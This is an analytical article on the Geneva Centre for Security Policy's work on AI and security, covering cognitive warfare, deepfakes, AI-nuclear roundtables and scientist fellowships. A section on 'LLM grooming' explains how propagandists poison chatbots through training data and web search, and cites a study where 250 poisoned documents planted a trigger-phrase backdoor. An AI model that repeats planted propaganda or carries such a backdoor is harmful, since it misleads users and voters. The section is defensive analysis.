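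The label also has consequences. Psychological operations are old, as Devidal (2026) pointed out in *Cognitive warfare* for the International Committee of the Red Cross, but military thinkers now describe the mind as a "sixth domain" alongside land, sea, air, cyberspace and outer space. If ordinary political argument counts as taking place on a battlefield, a government can more easily treat its critics as enemy forces. A narrower term, such as "covert foreign influence", would lose little that matters for policy.

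Verification would be even harder, because persuasive software runs on ordinary computers, where satellites cannot photograph it. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave a small, freely available model a second program to pick its most persuasive replies, its persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, roughly that of a much larger commercial model. Many such small models can run on a laptop. The brief proposes no way to check compliance. Social media companies can sometimes detect networks of fake accounts, but they would have to share the evidence, and the accused state could deny everything.

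States have tried to regulate propaganda before. In 1936 a conference in Geneva produced a League of Nations treaty against radio broadcasts that incited unrest abroad or spread false statements likely to harm international understanding. Nazi Germany and the United States never joined. Compliance was relatively easy to verify because anyone with a receiver could listen, whereas only the recipient sees what a chatbot writes in a private conversation.

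Free speech is the other difficulty. Russia or China could call foreign news reports, or grants to a human rights group, subversive, so democracies would be unwise to sign a treaty that banned messages for their content. A better approach, in line with the definition's emphasis on secrecy, would be for states to promise not to run fake accounts, impersonate news organisations or hide their funding of political campaigns abroad. Anyone could still argue for an unpopular view under their own name. Such a promise would be nearly as hard to verify, but it would at least give governments a common standard for accusing one another.

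### Deepfakes and a UN watchdog

Rickli had proposed an institution in an article a few weeks before the brief came out. *The National*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, published the article on 14 July 2023, four days before the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, and the World Economic Forum later reprinted it. The article began with deepfakes, which are fake images, recordings or videos that show people doing or saying things they never did.

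One of Rickli's examples was a video in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The voice and face movements showed that it was fake. The 2024 Ukraine paper dates the video to March 2023, a year too late. TRENDS, an Abu Dhabi research group, dates it to March 2022, and Rickli's own article places it less than a month after the invasion. In June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake speech by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law in Russia's border regions, and officials in Belgorod warned residents not to believe it.

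In *Does the UN need a watchdog to fight deepfakes and other AI threats?* (2023), Rickli supported a UN agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with expert knowledge and the power to regulate. He wanted scientists, companies and campaign groups to take part alongside governments, and suggested setting it up in Geneva.

The nuclear model suits some AI risks much better than others. The atomic agency can work because uranium and plutonium are scarce and the plants that process them are large. An AI agency might inspect the huge data centres that train the most advanced models, but it could do very little about a deepfake made at home. In July 2025 there was still no single international body for detecting manipulated media, according to Allwork.Space's *UN report urges global approach to detect AI driven deepfakes* (2025). The UN has since created a scientific panel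 on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva, according to WITNESS's *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These bodies provide the venue and some of the expertise Rickli wanted, but neither can regulate anyone.

### The Romanian election and cognitive security

On 6 December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won it two weeks earlier. Declassified intelligence described aggressive online operations in his favour and suggested that Russia was involved, which Moscow denied.

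Rickli and Tobias Knappe, a researcher at the centre, opened *Enhancing Cognitive Security and Societal Resilience to Counter Cognitive Warfare* (2025) with this case. They wrote that Georgescu's rise was reportedly driven by artificial accounts and content on TikTok and similar platforms, most of it from Russia-affiliated networks. However, according to a late December 2024 report by the Romanian news site Snoop, tax investigators found that money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had funded one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. The party said that others had hijacked its campaign. Nobody has shown how many votes the artificial accounts won, and many Romanians had their own reasons to reject the established parties. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, a centrist, won in May 2025.

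The case shows how interference can do harm without changing many minds. A court cancelled a national vote on suspicion of interference, which gave Georgescu's supporters a real grievance.

The paper's remedy is deterrence by denial, which means persuading an attacker that an attack will fail, rather than threatening retaliation as deterrence by punishment does. The society's defence is "cognitive security", a state in which malign influence cannot alter what people think. No free society could fully achieve that, so it is more useful as a goal to work towards than as a standard to meet. Deterrence also requires the attacker to notice that its campaigns are failing, but their effects are hard to measure, and they cost so little that the attacker may continue anyway. Resilience is still worth having for the protection it gives, even if it deters no one.

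Rickli and Knappe proposed four measures:

- Governments should raise public awareness, as Sweden does with a handbook called *Don't Be Fooled*.
- Schools should teach children to judge sources, as Finland does from primary school.
- Developers should build technology that rewards transparency and constructive debate. The paper's example is Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan uses to find proposals with support across opposing groups. The authors call it Taiwanese, but an American team created it.
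- Lawmakers should protect privacy and neurorights, especially as headsets that read brain signals reach consumers.

Education has some experimental support as a defence against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, given to some participants before they talked to a model that was trying to change their views. As the title indicates, the warning helped. It is cheap enough for a government or chatbot company to use widely, but it may soon become less effective if people see it every day.

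The paper reports that deepfake content rose tenfold in a year and that the average person encounters more than ten online scams a day, including about three deepfake videos. These figures deserve more caution because they appear to come from a blog by McAfee, which sells protection against scams.

### False text in chatbots' answers

Influence operations can also reach people through the chatbots they consult. In a later World Economic Forum article, *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, Rickli and Knappe described "LLM grooming", in which propagandists fill the web with false text for large language models to pick up.

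Danet (2025) explained in *LLM Grooming* that false text can reach a chatbot's answers by two routes. The first is through training data. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and a model learns which statements tend to follow which questions. If hundreds of sites repeat the same invented story, the model becomes more likely to repeat it too. The second, quicker route is through web search. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, copy passages from the results into the model's input and summarise them, so a false page can affect an answer within hours, without new training.

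Planting false material to change what chatbots say works best in what Rickli and Knappe call data voids, where little reliable information exists. A propagandist would struggle to change a chatbot's answer about who won the Second World War, because millions of pages give the correct one. It would be easier to get a chatbot to repeat an invented scandal about a mayoral candidate, since the planted pages may be the only ones on the subject. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reported that Russia was trying to contaminate training data, and The Soufan Center (2026) described chatbots citing material from influence operations.

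Rickli and Knappe also cite a study by Anthropic and British researchers in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model, making it produce gibberish when it encountered a particular trigger phrase. An attacker may therefore need little text for this simple form of sabotage. Giving a model a false but plausible view of politics, without a trigger and against many accurate pages, could take far more documents.

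Kalla's result is somewhat reassuring. A chatbot designed to argue against its users barely changed their opinions in eight weeks, so one that occasionally repeats propaganda is unlikely to have more effect on issues where people already have a view. The danger is greater when chatbots get plain facts wrong and users have no reason to doubt them. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were giving Americans wrong information about voting before the midterm elections. Such errors can stop people from voting without changing their opinions, for example if they go to a polling station on the wrong day.

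As one defence, Rickli and Knappe recommend that governments or companies train their own models on trusted, verified data. This would make it harder to contaminate a model through its training data, but a chatbot that searches the web would still need to assess the reliability of each page it finds. Someone would also have to decide which data are trustworthy, and a government could use that power to control what its citizens read.

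## Courses, expert meetings and links to UN diplomacy

The GCSP passes its analysis to officials mainly by teaching them. For 2026, Rickli's cluster listed two online courses, "The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies" on 12 May and "Looking at the Edge" on 3 November. Both cover AI as one of several subjects.

### What the courses teach

The cluster has offered the course *Looking at the Edge* since at least 2021. Its starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, which caught most organisations unprepared. The 2021 edition had four three-hour sessions over ten days in November. Rickli and Nicholas Davis, a former World Economic Forum executive, led the opening session on the state of the international system. Two other sessions covered specific risks, one on space and natural resources and the other on cyber security and AI. If cyber security and AI had equal time, AI got about an hour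 and a half. The remaining session covered how an organisation can withstand a crisis and communicate during it. The 2026 edition kept the same four risks and was for people who work on risk, foresight and strategy in governments, companies and charities.

The 2025 edition of the other course cost 1,275 Swiss francs, with discounts for early applicants and former GCSP students. According to GCSP's *The Combinatorial Impact of Frontier Technologies 2025*, executives and policymakers worked through case studies and planning exercises on AI, synthetic biology, neurotechnology, robotics, autonomous mobility, renewable energy and blockchain. These seven technologies make 21 pairs, so the teachers can have examined only a few closely. GCSP has announced a course called "Converging technologies" for 11 May 2027, which appears to be a successor.

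Officials who mainly want to learn about autonomous weapons might do better with a course from Al-Rodhan's part of the centre. *Transformative Technologies and Security 2025* offered seven and a half hours of live teaching over two days for 500 francs. The six speakers included Al-Rodhan and Maschmeyer, whose work on subversion Rickli had drawn on. Rickli was not one of the speakers.

### AI combined with synthetic biology

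Technologies converge when their combined effects exceed those of each alone. The cluster's most visible concern is the convergence of AI and synthetic biology.

Suppose someone with a little scientific training wants to make a dangerous virus. They have to find a genetic design that works, obtain the DNA and turn it into a live virus in a laboratory. If they have a one in ten chance of managing each task, their overall chance is 1 in 1,000. If an AI tool raised the chance of finding a design to one in two, the overall chance would be 5 in 1,000. Easy access to made-to-order DNA alone would have the same effect if it raised the chance of obtaining the DNA to one in two. With both, the overall chance would be 25 in 1,000.

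Each technology alone adds 4 in 1,000, but together they add 24 in 1,000. An analyst who studied AI and biology separately and added up the results would miss two-thirds of the increase. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever an attacker must succeed at several tasks in a row.

The example also shows the argument's weakest point, which is that better designs and cheaper DNA achieve very little if an amateur has almost no chance of completing the laboratory work. That work requires tacit knowledge, and Chertoff thought the same requirement would hold back armed groups with drones. But unlike a badly made drone, which crashes, a badly made virus may still spread and then evolve, as REAIM (2024) noted in its summary of a panel that Rickli moderated.

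*The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* (Rickli and Vllasi, 2025) overstates the biological case in claiming that natural pathogens can be lethal or spread widely but not both. Smallpox spread easily and killed about three in ten of the people it infected. The paper's broader point, that engineers could make a pathogen worse than the one they started with, doesn't depend on this claim.

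They recommend studying such combinations with network analysis, which traces how a failure in one system spreads to others, and with Monte Carlo simulations. For the virus example, a computer would run the scenario thousands of times with different odds for each task and report the range of results. This is a good way to show how uncertain an estimate is, but it can't supply the missing data on what attackers can do.

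Governments can act without that data. They could require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. If this returned the chance of obtaining the DNA to one in ten, the overall chance in the example would fall from 25 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, even with the AI tool freely available. Convergence also helps defenders. Speakers at GCSP's webinar *The Good, the Bad and The Ugly* (2021) pointed out that researchers had used synthetic biology to turn the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus into a candidate vaccine within days.

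### Scientists as translators

That webinar introduced the Polymath Initiative, which Rickli founded and directs. The initiative gives scientists a two-year fellowship so they can act as "translators" between their field and government. GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative* dates the launch to May 2021, while the centre's report on the webinar dates it to 7 December, when the public first heard about it.

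Applicants need strong technical expertise in AI, cyber security, neurotechnology or synthetic biology, and must be willing to explain their work to people outside their field. Fellows take part in the centre's courses, workshops and events in their first year and can write for its publications in their second. The first fellows were Sandra Scott-Hayward, a computer scientist in Belfast; Ricardo Chavarriaga, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on neurotechnology; and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Barry O'Sullivan (AI), Kate Adamala (synthetic biology) and Renaud Jolivet (neurotechnology) followed in 2023.

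Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which the GCSP published in November 2022, is probably the clearest example of what the initiative can produce. He warned that thousands of people might soon be able to release new pandemics. He argued that governments should delay this by screening DNA orders and discouraging the most dangerous research, detect outbreaks early by sequencing genetic material in samples such as wastewater, and defend people with better protective equipment and germicidal lighting. Because a good mask works even against a new virus, the paper offers a practical example of the resilience that the cluster argues for in general.

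Adamala reached a larger audience. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. Adamala had once worked towards a mirror cell herself, which made the warning more credible. The initiative lists the article among its publications, but many other institutions contributed, and she might well have signed it without the fellowship. The publication list also goes back to articles Rickli wrote in 2018, three years before the initiative began, so it is a poor measure of the initiative's results.

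The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has funded fellowships since the start. For 2025 to 2027 it is funding two, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker focused on catastrophic risks, is funding two more. The fund is the most likely donor for the two new fellows whose funders the GCSP's annual report did not name.

The fellows also speak at REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI. In 2024 Adamala, O'Sullivan and Jolivet joined Simon Cleobury, the GCSP's head of arms control and disarmament, on a panel that Rickli moderated. According to REAIM, the panel said the existing arms control system had no dedicated forum for these technologies. It suggested adding scientific reviews to treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, or setting up a group of scientists to advise governments. It also thought neurotechnology's future was too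 uncertain for regulation and preferred a large shared research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whereas "Peace of Mind" had called for closer regulation of neurotechnology a year earlier.

### A working group for defence academies

Rickli also has an audience in the Partnership for Peace Consortium (PfPC), a network of defence academies and security institutes from NATO and partner countries. PfPC's *ESC Working Group* lists him as co-chair of the consortium's group on emerging security challenges with Falk Tettweiler, a lieutenant colonel at the George C. Marshall Center in Germany. Few academies can afford their own specialists on every new technology, so the group pools experts and prepares policy papers and teaching material.

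In August 2024 the group held a conference at the GCSP on what synthetic biology and generative AI mean for international security. It returned in June 2025 for a workshop on emerging technologies and leadership. Other meetings have covered swarms, cyberattacks, neurotechnology and cognitive warfare.

The article by Rickli and Vllasi reviews this work from the chair's perspective. It reports a few general conclusions, for example that generative AI makes convincing fake media easier to produce, and cites published research to support them. It doesn't identify who argued for or against them, so readers can't tell whether the experts disagreed.

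The article's most useful idea is to define "catastrophic" and "existential" risks by the functions they threaten. Some researchers call a disaster catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people, so one that kills 99 million falls into a lower category. Rickli and Vllasi instead call a risk existential if it threatens a function that an organisation or society could not exist without, and catastrophic if it disrupts a key function. For a hospital, losing all electricity for a month could be existential, while losing its appointment system might be catastrophic. Planners then know what to protect first, whatever causes the failure. The drawback is that the words no longer indicate scale, so a small company's bankruptcy counts as existential even though no government would treat it like a nuclear war.

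The group has also published a reference curriculum on hybrid threats, which combine military force with tools such as cyberattacks and propaganda. The curriculum could be more influential than any single workshop because academies can build their own courses from it for years.

Rickli also reaches people in power through roles outside the centre. These include advising the Future Society, a policy organisation, on AI and helping to edit the World Economic Forum's online map of international security issues, according to his biography on the Forum's website. He has also served on a board that advises the chief of the Swiss armed forces on digitalisation, according to a speaker profile from the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology. That role gives him more direct access to a decision-maker than most of the centre's events do.

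### Experts from the five nuclear powers

On 24 June 2024 the GCSP held an online meeting on AI and nuclear weapons for experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The meeting was part of a series that the centre runs with the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) describes the participants as non-government experts but doesn't name them or the GCSP department responsible. It also doesn't mention Rickli, although he wrote a chapter on AI and nuclear strategy for SIPRI in 2019.

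The experts worried most about speed, since AI could leave leaders less time to question a warning. They also saw that a promise to keep a human in charge is not enough. A president may make the final decision alone but base it on a briefing that an adviser compiled with AI. If the adviser trusts the software too much, the president cannot easily tell.

The experts were pessimistic about agreements. The five governments had not even jointly declared that humans would remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use, although the three Western powers had said something similar together and the other two had each done so alone. The experts thought a joint declaration was achievable if governments kept it separate from their other disputes. Meanwhile, each country could review its own systems for ways they might fail.

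In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the experts had recommended, but the timing is weak evidence that they influenced the agreement, because American and Chinese officials had held their own talks on AI in Geneva that May and Washington had been pressing for such a commitment.

A follow-up meeting in Geneva that December went into more detail, and the two organisers published different accounts of it. GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) lists among the experts' key observations that armed forces should not use neural networks in any military system, because their behaviour is too unpredictable. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) allows for such software in threat detection, provided that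 leaders have another source to compare it with. GCSP also calls transparency critical, whereas Strategic Foresight Group calls it an ideal that would need verification measures nobody could put in place soon.

The GCSP warns that participants disagreed and that its summary is not a consensus document. The partner's version is more realistic on neural networks, which armies already use to recognise objects in images. But an outsider can't tell which version better reflects what the experts said.

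Such meetings have advantages over formal negotiations. To learn how Americans react, a retired Chinese general can suggest at a private roundtable that the five powers inspect one another's AI systems, and Beijing remains free to ignore the idea. If a Chinese diplomat suggested it, other governments would treat it as an offer that Beijing had to defend or withdraw. GCSP presents its discreet dialogues as a way to develop policy options and trust when official channels are not working well. It tries the same approach on less sensitive subjects, and in December 2025 it brought American and Chinese experts together in Vienna to discuss cooperation on AI and nuclear energy, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

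Confidentiality lets people speak freely at the GCSP's roundtables, but it also makes the results hard to trace. An official who takes an idea from a private meeting has no reason to say where it came from and may have promised not to. Historians credit the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met during the Cold War, with helping to prepare arms control agreements, but much of the evidence came from memoirs and archives decades later. For now, the GCSP can show that experts from all five countries kept talking, but not that any government changed its plans as a result.

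### The UN talks and a proposed compact

Rickli works more publicly at the UN, where he represents the GCSP in the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. He can address delegates and talk to them between sessions, and many of their ambassadors already know the centre from its Foundation Council. His influence on their texts would still be hard to isolate. The centre's 2024 statement called for human control, but the Red Cross and dozens of governments had already done so, and the wording of any such rule would not be enough to trace it to the centre.

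For years there was little text to influence. Rickli and Vllasi noted that the group's main agreement was a set of eleven non-binding principles from 2019. These confirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

In July 2026 the GCSP hosted the launch of a much broader proposal, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The Strategic Foresight Group wrote it, and the GCSP says in a disclaimer that the authors are responsible for its content. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes a practical framework for international cooperation that governments would set up before a major crisis forces them to act. Diplomats, parliamentarians, scientists and humanitarian and security experts discussed what the framework could borrow from the Red Cross, the landmine ban and arms control agreements.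 The centre's announcement doesn't mention Rickli.

The landmine ban is an awkward model for a compact on extreme AI risks. It has done a great deal of good without the largest military powers because every country that joins can stop laying mines and clear its own land. But if an AI system could cause harm worldwide, a country gains little safety from joining a compact while the countries with the most advanced developers stay out. Arms control between rivals is a closer precedent, though it has usually depended on each side being able to count the weapons.

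The talks on autonomous weapons include the main military powers, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

A voluntary text would still have some value, because armies could write it into their manuals and purchasing contracts, and other governments could cite it after an unlawful attack. It would do much less about the danger from armed groups, which Rickli raised with the convention's members in 2015.
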